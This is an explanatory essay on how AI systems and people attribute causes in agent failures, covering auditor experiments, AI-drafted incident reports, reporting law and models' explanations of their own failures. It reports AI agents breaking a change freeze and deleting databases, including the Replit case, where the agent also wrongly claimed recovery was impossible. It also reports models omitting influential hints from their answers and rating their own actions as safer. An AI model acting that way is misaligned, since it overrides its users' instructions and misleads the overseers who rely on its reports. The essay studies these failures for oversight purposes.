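The auditor named the right link in 63.9% of the GPT runs and 63.3% of the Claude runs when it read the raw documents. When it read the agents' reports instead, it was right in 26.0% of the GPT runs and 63.2% of the Claude runs. An auditor that always named the same link would be right 20% of the time. When an agent raised an alarm, its report stated the suspected origin, and in 95% of runs the auditor chose a link that some agent had suggested. No agent had suggested the true link in 59.5% of the GPT runs. In those runs, the auditor was right 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw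 documents.

Arslan then deleted the clause and left everything else in the reports unchanged:

| Agents | Was the true link among their suggestions? | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

On these figures, deleting the clause does more good than harm once the agents miss the true link in slightly more than a quarter of runs. The Claude agents missed it in about 27%, close to that threshold, which is why deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy in their runs.

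When the agents were wrong, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did better as auditors without the clause, by 8.5 to 39 points. In a second simulation, in which software passed through six vendors, the gains were 48 and 61 points, with no clear loss when the agents were right.

The auditor also read reports from runs that contained no defect, and was told that "no defect" could be the correct answer. When every agent had stayed silent, it accused nobody in 7,996 runs. When an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT runs and 62.6% of the Claude runs. These accusations are identification errors, as are the wrong answers in the runs with a defect, because each defect entered at only one link and the auditor was therefore not choosing among several true causes.

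### Where the fault sits

The position of the defect had a large effect on accuracy. These are the results for the GPT runs in which no agent had suggested the true link:

| Link where the defect entered | Correct with the clause | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 73.5% |

Without the clause, the auditor located late defects much more easily than early ones. Arslan suggests that the evidence for a late defect may be more recent in the record, but doesn't claim to have shown this. The auditor's difficulty with early defects resembles people's preference for the latest event, though it could reflect how much evidence each defect left. The GPT agents had the opposite tendency and blamed link 1 for 95% of the missing records they reported.

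An agent's position in the chain also made it appear loyal to its own company. With six companies in the chain, the GPT agents correctly traced a defect to their own company in 6.1% of cases and to another company in 37.2%. For the Claude agents, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%. When each company owns one link, a defect from an agent's own company is one that entered at that agent's link. The agent sees the defect in its incoming material and therefore blames someone earlier in the chain.

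To separate the two explanations, Arslan looked at runs where one company owned all six links, so no agent had a rival to blame. Accuracy for agents one link after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on their position. When three companies shared the chain, accuracy at the same positions was nearly the same (97.6% instead of 97.7%, for example), so company boundaries did not explain the variation.

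### Do models blame the agent that broke a rule?

None of this research shows that AI systems prefer to blame abnormal causes. A high score on Who&When can't reveal such a preference, because the labelled step is already an action that an expert considered wrong. Arslan came closest to a direct test by checking whether agents blame the role whose duty the defect involves. For example, they might blame quality control for a missing quality-control sign-off, wherever the defect had entered. The type of document varied at random, and the GPT agents blamed link 1 in 88% to 98% of cases for each of the four types reported. This is evidence against blame by role in this model, but the agents blamed link 1 so often that any other influence would be hard to detect. In addition, no version of the story changed who was allowed to do what.

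A model that seems to blame the rule-breaker may instead be responding to visible error messages. Ge and colleagues describe a run in which agents had to find a figure in a university paper. A badly worded web search at step 3 misled them, and a later retry did no better. But a model reading the log blamed an agent that had tried to open a file, a step where the log contained "Error" and "file not found". Wang and colleagues likewise write that models often overemphasise conspicuous deviations. Forbidden actions often trigger error messages, for example when a system refuses access, so a model that only looks for such messages would often name the rule-breaker.

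Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the internal computations of seven small open models, and the probes usually located the faulty step far better than the models' own answers did. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the best score on the shorter runs was 14.3% by prompting and 47.6% by probe. But the training runs were labelled, so the probes may have partly learned where in a log the labelled step tends to be.

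An experiment could separate these influences by adapting the story of the two scripts to a log with several agents. One agent renames a folder and another compresses old files. Both do so competently, but an undiscovered fault in the export tool makes the export fail if both have happened. Four features would vary independently:

- which of the two actions the company's policy forbids
- which action comes first
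- which action triggers a harmless error message
- whether the export fails only after both actions or after either one.

Every story would then have sixteen versions. The policy should appear in the same place and have the same length in each, so that the forbidden action doesn't stand out merely because the log contains more text about it. The researchers should also rerun the export without each action in turn, to confirm that the causes combine as intended.

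If a model's answer follows the order of the actions or the error message instead of the policy, we can explain it without assuming a preference for blaming rule-breakers. If the answer follows the policy, comparing answers across the two causal structures distinguishes the same kinds of judge as the test with the two scripts.

Getting the 236 answers calculated for that test would require about fifteen stories here, each in all sixteen versions. Some of the questions should again allow more than one culprit.

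## What AI-written incident reports and oversight summaries leave out

After investigators find the causes of a failure, some companies now have a language model write the first draft of the report. Many readers see only a short summary of that report. A causal factor that the investigation identified can be missing from the report or the summary, because each shorter version has to leave something out.

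### From the record to two sentences

Suppose a model drafts the report on the invented database incident. The raw record consists of the database log, the engineers' chat and the access settings. The log shows the script starting at 14:02, the harmless warning a second later and the deletion at 14:03. In the chat, an engineer wonders why the agent could delete that table, and a colleague answers that it always could. The access settings date its delete permission to eight months earlier.

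From this record, the model drafts a long version:

> At 14:02, on the second day of the change freeze, the coding agent ran a script on the production database, and one line of it deleted the customer records table. The agent's instructions included the freeze. Its account has been able to delete any production table since launch, which company policy permits. An engineer noticed the loss at 14:31 and suspended the agent.

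It then shortens this for the managers:

> During a change freeze, an AI coding agent ran an unauthorised script that deleted a table of customer records. Engineers suspended the agent and are reviewing how it handles freeze instructions.

The short version is true, but it leaves out the delete right. A monitoring tool could also have left it out earlier by passing on only that day's events. The only trace would then be the exchange in the chat, which a model could easily mistake for an aside.

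The omission also affects what gets fixed. A manager who reads only about the freeze will focus on the freeze, although restricting the delete permission could prevent many more losses, as in the example of the twelve incidents.

Lack of space isn't the reason. Both of these summaries have 31 words:

> An AI coding agent broke a change freeze and deleted a table of customer records, using a permission it had held since launch. Engineers suspended the agent and are reviewing permissions.

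### What Google's analysts found missing

An invented example can show where a model might leave out a factor, but not how often models do so. The closest evidence comes from *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, in which Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied 50 closed security incidents at Google. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each incident's file without the final summary and had it write a new one.

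Eighteen security analysts took part in the study. In the first experiment, 15 of them read incident files and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They said the model's summary lacked critical details in 73 comparisons (35%) and contained inaccuracies in 89 (42%). Several analysts judged each incident, so these percentages are shares of comparisons rather than of summaries. In 87 comparisons, analysts credited the model's summary with relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

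Kramer and colleagues don't report how many of the missing details were causal factors. Most of the complaints they quote are about other details, such as what a compromised machine contained, whether anyone had used a leaked key, or which steps engineers had taken afterwards.

One example does involve causes. It comes from a second experiment, in which analysts edited the model's drafts. One draft said that an intrusion had compromised a cloud project, leading to the shutdown of the affected machine. The analyst added that the attacker had probably got in through a weak password on an administrator account exposed to remote access. Like the short summary of the lost table, the draft mentioned the attack but not the conditions that let it succeed. However, a weak password breaks ordinary security rules, so this example doesn't show the model leaving out a permitted factor.

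The prompt may explain some of the omissions. It called for two or three sentences on what happened, what the investigation found, how people responded and the current status. None of these points is specifically about causes, although one of the two sample summaries in the prompt explained how an attacker got in. The incident files also had a field for suspected causes, with labels such as "weak password", so the model could often have found a cause without inferring it.

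The inaccuracies the analysts describe are mostly about severity or who did what. But one analyst objected that the model had stated a guess about how a key had leaked, which is closer to an identification error.

Two analysts who had not taken part earlier compared model drafts that analysts had edited with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the originals in 17. But the people who wrote the originals may have been under more time pressure than analysts in an experiment. Their summaries were also shorter, with a median of 264 characters against 345 for the edited drafts. The judges never saw the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

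Google ran the study in 2024, and current models would probably make fewer factual errors. Their summaries wouldn't necessarily include more background conditions, though, since a summary can be accurate without them.

### How a template shapes the report

Many companies write reports by filling in a template, and its headings influence which factors the report includes. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, publishes an *Incident Variables Reference* that lists the fields its AI can fill in. Six are for postmortems, the reports written after an incident: a summary, an overview of the services involved, a key timeline, the customer impact, the lessons learned and a list of action items. None of these six fields is for causes. The reference does list an AI-generated summary of "contributing factors", but only for notifications, the messages sent out about an incident.

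The delete right doesn't fit well into these fields. The incident timeline starts long after launch, and the right had no impact on customers until the agent used it. It could appear under lessons learned, but only if somebody has already recognised it as a problem.

A sample in Datadog's *Get an AI-generated incident postmortem* shows how this can happen. Its executive summary begins, "A database failover caused a 30-minute service outage". (A failover is a switch to a backup system.) The lessons-learned field lists the need to test failovers under realistic load. If the lack of such tests helped cause the outage, the sample presents only the failover as a cause and treats the missing tests as future work. Anyone who later counted causes across reports would then miss the lack of testing. The sample was made up for technical documentation, so it shows what the format allows but may not reflect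 what Datadog's model usually writes.

Companies can also write their own headings. A sample template on Datadog's blog has one called "Root Cause", which encourages the writer to pick a single cause. A heading such as "What had to be true for this to happen" would let the writer include the permission too.

A report heading doesn't help if the model never receives the information that belongs under it. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes an early version of Datadog's drafting tool. It gave the models, which included GPT-4, the incident's recorded details and the engineers' chat, but no data about the company's infrastructure, so they couldn't work out how systems were related or what had caused the incident. Human authors were also better at describing the technical context. That context includes background conditions such as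 permissions and settings, so the tool was weakest at describing them.

### A report that meets no test

The engineer Lorin Hochstein expects readers to overlook such gaps. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, June 2026), he argued that a model's reports are more dangerous than its code. People test code before they rely on it, and they can check a model's diagnosis during an outage by whether it helps end the outage. A wrong report has no such immediate consequence and can look right to anyone who doesn't know the details.

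Hochstein worries that models will invent connections between systems and miss real ones. An author who has to explain an incident in their own words discovers what they haven't understood, but someone who approves a finished draft may not. A model also doesn't interview the people involved, and in the database incident, interviews might be the only way to learn that the agent had always had delete permission. Hochstein doesn't object to models gathering material for a report.

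One of the Google analysts similarly said that writing a summary forces the writer to step back from the details and check that the investigation followed every lead.

The contrast with code is slightly overstated, because people can test some of the causal claims in a report. Engineers could run the agent's script on a copy of the database, once from an account with permission to delete and once from an account without it. But they will run this test only if somebody has thought of the permission. Checking the short summary against the log wouldn't help either, because everything in the summary is correct. Hochstein's argument is therefore strongest when a report leaves out a cause.

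One argument for automated drafts is that responders have little time. Le and colleagues point out that they have often moved on to the next urgent problem before they can write up the last one. Their tool produced a draft in under a minute, linked important statements to their sources and captured logged events well. It worked best on incidents of low or middling severity. Many of those might otherwise get no report at all, and a manager can't find a factor shared by twelve incidents if nobody has written them up. Le and colleagues also wanted engineers to keep learning by writing, so they clearly marked the drafts as drafts and showed which text the AI had produced.

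### Where human investigators stop

Human investigators leave out background conditions too. In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that an accident's causes can be traced back without end, so every investigation needs a stopping point. Investigators may stop because the evidence runs out, because they reach a familiar abnormal event that seems to explain the accident, or because they find something they know how to fix. A person's mistake often meets the last two conditions, and the company can fix it by retraining the person. Amazon's statement that its outage was due to "user error" stops at such a mistake.

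Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews, in which reviewers assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for what made the mistake possible. Datadog applied a similar standard to its AI drafts by asking engineers whether the text contained blame.

Removing blame from a report doesn't necessarily add the background conditions. "A script ran during the freeze" contains no accusation but still omits the permission to delete. In Hitchcock and Knobe's machine story, people singled out the faulty wire as the cause although no person had done anything wrong. The useful part of a blameless review is asking what made the action possible, and a company might skip it when an AI agent is involved. Nobody needs to protect the agent's feelings or career, so reviewers may be satisfied to stop at "the agent ignored its instructions."

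A stricter format requires several kinds of cause in every report. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes eight weeks in the life of a personal-assistant system built on language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs. In 22 incidents, something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. Before anyone could fix the problem, the report had to name three things:

- the trigger, which is the event that set off the failure
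- the amplifier, which is the design flaw that let it spread
- the concealer, which is whatever kept people from noticing it.

In one incident, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail, and the program saved the resulting error messages as research notes. A model looking for themes in the notes then turned the errors into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine digest. The malformed character triggered the incident, and the logging mistake amplified it. Because malformed characters will keep arriving, the most important of several repairs was a one-time edit of a few characters that kept error messages out of the notes.

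Wu reports that every failure that recurred had received a fix aimed only at the trigger. For example, engineers repaired a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. This supports recording more than the trigger, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one system, whose owner classified the incidents with Claude. Claude also helped write the reports and the paper. No independent person checked the classifications, and the study had no comparison group of incidents investigated another way.

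For the lost table, the format would list the freeze violation as the trigger and the delete right as the amplifier. But an investigator might leave the amplifier blank, because an amplifier is supposed to be a flaw and the company had granted the right on purpose. Another step in the same protocol avoids this problem. It requires the author to explain why the failure happened now and not before by listing the conditions that occurred together for the first time. Each condition may be harmless alone and may have existed for months. An investigator can list these conditions without deciding whether anyone did something wrong.

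The third category needs care because something that hides a problem often contributes to a different outcome. If nobody had noticed the missing table for a week, a broken alert would help explain the week of damage but not the deletion.

### Summaries for supervisors

An oversight summary is a short account of an AI system's activity for the people who supervise it. Most cover days when nothing seems to have gone wrong. A writer who reports only what is new each day might mention the agent's permission to delete in the week of launch and never again. By the time the agent breaks a freeze, its current supervisor may never have read about that permission.

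Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Wu's incidents do show that summaries can mislead supervisors in other ways. In the false platform crisis, the digest reported an event that had not occurred, which is worse than omitting one. People reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu warns that this share may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The tests also did poorly partly because of how silent failures were defined, since a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent.

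A daily check by another model helped somewhat. That model found real faults in the previous day's output, including an invented claim, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off when it had only seen a sample of it.

In the longest of the silent failures, a backup to an external disk kept failing for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the program that ran it. The same restriction blocked the tools that engineers used to investigate, so the tools returned nothing, and the engineers recorded the empty results as normal. In causal selection, a factor that looks normal tends to become a background condition, so a summary should distinguish "we checked this and it was normal" from "we couldn't check this".

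A supervisor could also receive a fixed list of what the system can do, with the date someone last reviewed each item. An entry such as "Can delete any production table; granted at launch; never reviewed" takes one line and appears whether or not anyone finds it newsworthy. The list would be especially useful if the system writes the summary itself, since a model's account of its own conduct has further problems.

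### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents could force companies to record background conditions, but most of the new rules say little about causes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a report of a "critical safety incident" must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, and a short and plain statement about it. The reasons concern how the incident meets the legal definition, not what caused it. Losing a table of customer records would not normally qualify, because the definition focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

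New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same items as California's law, including whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but does not mention causes. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. New York developers may file an amended report after learning more, but don't have to.

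Under *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Narrowing an agent's permissions right after an incident could be such an alteration, so an investigator should record the permissions first.

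| Rule | What the report must say about causes | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing specific | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing specific | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link or its likelihood triggers the report, and an investigation follows | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Planned for August 2026, but see below |

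In 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73 of the AI Act. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Forum doesn't list Article 73 as postponed, so it may formally apply already, but it can hardly have much effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply too.

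The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts the but-for test. It also counts indirect causes, such as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result.

But the draft excludes incidents "due to" unexpected errors by users, which could reintroduce causal selection. Suppose a system misreads a scan, and the doctor skips a check that would have revealed the mistake. Both errors were necessary for the patient's injury. A provider that selects the misreading as the cause would report the incident, while one that selects the doctor's error might conclude that it has nothing to report. The final guidance could prevent this by stating that a user's error doesn't cancel the system's contribution.

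The European rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more explicit. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a report that includes a root cause analysis and the factors that contributed to the model's harmful output, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards. The phrase "factors that contributed" is broad enough to include the delete right, although it was neither a harmful input nor a failed safeguard.

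Official statistics will also lack whatever the reports omit. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency services office to send the legislature a yearly report on these incidents from January 2027. New York will publish anonymised, aggregated information from 2028. If developers mention only what was unusual that day in their short statements, officials will have the same difficulty as the manager with twelve reports and twelve different root causes.

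### A procedure for drafting

A company can go further than the law requires. The following steps work whether a person or a model writes the draft.

1. List the necessary factors before ranking them. For each candidate, establish whether the failure would have happened without it, if possible by rerunning the events. Include permissions, settings and missing checks. If either of two factors was enough, list both, even though neither was necessary.
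2. Record how common each factor is when nothing fails.
3. State the purpose of the ranking.
4. Keep the full list linked to every summary.

No list can contain every necessary factor, so a report can reasonably limit itself to those that the company or its suppliers could change. This is still a kind of selection, but it doesn't depend on whether a factor was unusual or forbidden.

In the earlier figures for the database incident, 91 of every 100 freezes end without a loss. The agent breaks the freeze in one of those 91 and has the right to delete in 81 of them. If the script runs only when the agent breaks a freeze, the log warning is as rare as the violation.

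| Candidate | Would the table have survived without it? | Present in freezes without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze violation | Yes | 1% |
| Delete right | Yes | 89% |
| Log warning | No | 1% |

The order of the steps matters because the first step removes the harmless warning level. A drafter who began with rarity would group it with the violation. From the 89% figure, readers can see that most accounts have the delete right and that the hazard is therefore widespread. Fault-free profiles supply similar figures for diagnosis, where a high rate lowers a signal's rank, but a report should keep the high rate visible.

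Which factor comes first depends on the purpose of the list. If the reader wants to know what was different that day, the violation comes first. If the aim is to prevent further losses, the delete right may come first, depending on how many other events could lead to its misuse. If the company is deciding who should answer for the loss, it has to look at people's duties, because a factor's rarity and the value of repairing it don't settle who is responsible. A one-line heading such as "Causes, ranked by how many future losses a repair would prevent" shows readers how to use the list.

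In the fourth step, the drafter numbers the factors and attaches the relevant numbers to each shorter version. The managers' summary of the lost table would then include a note such as "Covers factor 1 of 2", with a link to the other factor. A simple program could flag any summary that omits a factor. This partly answers Hochstein, because it provides a test for omissions, which otherwise have none. The test covers only listed factors, so someone who knows the system still has to check the list.

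Nobody seems to have tested whether this procedure prevents incidents, and for a minor fault it may take more time than it saves. Researchers could more easily test what a model leaves out when it shortens a report. They could give the model a long draft that describes two necessary factors at equal length, ask for a two-sentence summary, and record which factors remain. Swapping which factor the company's policy forbids, as in the story of the two scripts, would show whether the policy affects which factor the model keeps.

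## How models explain their own failures

After the coding agent in the invented incident deletes the table, somebody will probably ask it why. Its answer is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it acted as it did. A person giving such an account may remember what they were thinking at the time, but a model may have no comparable memory, so it helps to ask where its answer could come from.

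### What a model can draw on

The most obvious source for an agent's explanation of its own failure is the log, which contains the conversation, the commands the agent ran and the results. From the log, the agent can tell that it ran a script and that a freeze was in force. Anyone else could learn this from the log too, so an explanation based on the log alone deserves no more trust when it comes from the agent than when it comes from another reader.

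Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text may still be available when someone asks for an explanation, but it can leave out factors that affected the action. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30.

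A model might also have some access to its own internal computations, which no transcript records. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a concept directly to a model's internal numbers. After they added "poetry", the model reported an intruding thought, perhaps about language or poetry, but said it might be imagining this.

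Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its internal activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. An agent with this ability might notice that a run was odd without knowing why it had executed the script.

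Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model understands its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. They trained two small models on identical data about how one of them reacted to changes in a prompt. That model predicted its own reactions no better than the other did, and the result was the same when they swapped the roles.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that observers predicted a model's other answers better when they saw its own explanation of an answer than when they saw an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, too small to justify taking an agent's word for why it failed. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed and cites classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused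 their choices.

### How often the stated reasons match

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it mentions a factor when, and only when, that factor changed the decision. They test this by inserting a word into a question. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy. There are four possible results:

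| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | Faithful | Leaves out a real cause |
| Factor made no difference | Names something that was not a cause | Faithful |

Naming a factor that made no difference is an identification error. Leaving out a real cause may be causal selection if the explanation names another real cause instead, but most tests don't distinguish this from an explanation that names no real cause at all.

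Many tests of models' explanations plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the lowest-scoring model acknowledged it in its reasoning in 39.7% of cases and the highest-scoring model in 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these figures depend partly on the method used.

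Users often see only the final answer, which tends to reveal less than the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 wrong answers that agreed with the hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained a word associated with the hint but the answer did not. Both contained one in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest score in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not its answer 92.5% of the time. Keyword matching is crude, since words such as "pattern" can appear for other reasons. Some models might also have given the same wrong answer without a hint.

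One kind of hint presented the answer as leaked or unauthorised information, so using it broke a rule. If models are more likely to name rule-breaking factors when they explain themselves, their answers should mention this hint more often than a hint that gave a professor's opinion. In Young's data, the answers mentioned the professor in about 59% of cases and the leaked information in about 20%.

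That is the opposite of the abnormal-cause effect, and might mean that models avoid admitting to a violation. However, Young also describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Neither study used the same hint while changing only whether the model was allowed to use it, so the effect of breaking a rule remains unclear.

Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer doesn't reliably produce a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models "why did you answer X?" after a cue had changed their answers. Their explanations cited the cue in 0–38% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Training the larger model on the results of earlier experiments raised this to 61–70%, but its explanations also cited the cue in about 30% of cases where the cue had made no difference. After training, the smaller model's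 explanations cited the cue about equally often whether or not it had affected the answer.

Cheah and colleagues had more success by rewarding small models for mentioning the right factors in their explanations. The correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Models trained only to predict which factors had changed their answers learned to do so, but still struggled to mention those factors in their explanations.

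Mayne and colleagues measured something more general, namely whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, pairs of similar questions, for example about two patients who differed in one or two details. Five other models then tried to predict the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

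gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information. But about 5–15% of them misled all five observers into predicting wrongly.

### Two answers that leave out the same tendency

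The agent in the invented incident breaks one freeze in ten. Its violation on the day of the loss was unusual, but its tendency to break freezes was there all along, like the delete right. People tend to leave such constant factors out of the comparison, as they did with the ball that Joe was certain to draw. A single log doesn't reveal this tendency either, because it records only one run.

An agent that answers "I violated the freeze" may be responding to the wording of the question. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's observation that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". "Why did you run a script during the freeze?" means "Why did you do that rather than obey the freeze?", so the natural answer is about the violation. "Why could you delete that table?" would direct attention to the agent's permission to delete it. To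 learn about the agent's tendency to run scripts during freezes, somebody would have to ask "Why do you sometimes run scripts during a freeze?"

The agent might instead answer that the freeze notice was unclear, or that an alarming log warning had appeared. An unusual circumstance outside the agent works as an excuse because it suggests the failure won't happen again once the circumstance has passed. The agent could give this answer without anything like a person's wish to shift blame, since the log contains the notice and the warning but not the agent's own tendency. Similarly, Arslan's agents seemed loyal to their own companies when their answers depended on their position in the chain.

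A researcher could separate the two distortions by keeping the log the same and changing one thing at a time. Asking "What caused the loss?" instead of "Why did you break the freeze?" would show how much the question affects the explanation. Presenting the log as another agent's would show whether the model mentions outside circumstances more often when the failure is its own.

There is some reason to expect models to explain their own failures differently from those of others. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears to be their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it came from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when the same claim appeared in their own reasoning.

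Changing the situation can reveal a tendency that a model's explanation leaves out. In one of Mayne and colleagues' dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A tendency to spare the women could explain both choices, but the stated rule explains only the first.

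Karvonen and colleagues found a more ordinary example, in which a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Nobody could have identified this pattern from the original conversation alone.

### Sharing credit and blame

How an agent divides responsibility with a partner gives some indication of whether it makes excuses. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents play a game that 764 people had already played. Two partners each choose one of nine locations, then go to the midpoint of their choices and share the result. Locations further out offer larger rewards but a higher risk that a predator will catch the pair. After each of 60 rounds, each partner divides the credit for a success or the blame for a failure on a scale from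 0 to 1.

On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. The agents' self-serving gap was smaller, at 0.031.

In both groups, a player who had chosen a riskier location than their partner accepted more responsibility. The size of this effect depended on the result:

| | Effect of the riskier choice after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.042 | 0.066 |
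| AI agents | 0.049 | 0.036 |

When things went wrong, people gave more weight to who had taken the greater risk, while the agents gave it less. In an incident report on a loss for which two agents share responsibility, the one that took the bigger risk might therefore accept less blame than a person in its place would.

The study is only indirect evidence about causal selection. Nobody in the game broke a rule, and players could assign responsibility only to themselves or their partner, so an agent could not blame an unusual circumstance. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and their prompts told them to be cautious, neutral or bold. The agents' judgments of responsibility had little connection with how far they adjusted their choices to their partner's. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight.

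### The Replit agent's account

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a database. According to SFist (2025), when the angry user questioned it, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and admitted that it had "panicked" and ignored a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the severity of the disaster at 95 out of 100.

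Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Besides separating the databases, he announced two other changes, according to Fortune. The three address rather different causes:

| Change | Problem it addresses | What the agent said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and production databases | An agent doing development work could alter live data | Nothing in the quoted answers |
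| A "planning-only" mode | Users had no safe way to work with the agent without risking live code | It had broken the freeze, but nothing about how to enforce one |
| Better rollback | Recovering the data was uncertain | Recovery was impossible, which was wrong |

The first change addresses a but-for cause of the data loss. If the agent hadn't been able to reach the production database, breaking the freeze would not have destroyed the data in it. The rollback relates to how long the damage lasted and doesn't explain why the agent deleted the database. The list of fixes is also not a complete list of causes, because a company fixes only what it knows how to fix.

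The agent's emphasis on broken rules fits the first distortion. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes one answer in which the agent acknowledged that the user, Jason Lemkin, was "not okay with me making database changes without permission", so the agent was partly repeating his complaint. Still, the press quoted only some of the agent's answers, and the agent may have mentioned its database access in others.

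"Panicked" is a different sort of claim because it describes an internal state. None of the published evidence supports it, and it makes the deletion sound like a momentary lapse. A user would learn more from knowing how often the agent acts against instructions. The announced changes don't address that question either, but they limit the damage from such actions, which may be the more dependable fix.

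The agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY.

### Checking an explanation with reruns

Checking a stated cause takes more work. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old customer accounts by five o'clock, and the agent also deletes some active ones. The instruction didn't define "old". When asked what went wrong, the agent gives the deadline as the cause.

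The company restores the starting conditions and runs the task 100 times, then another 100 times with each suspected cause removed:

| Version of the task | Failures in 100 reruns | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | – |
| Clear instruction instead of the ambiguous one | 5 | 35 fewer |
| No deadline | 38 | 2 fewer |

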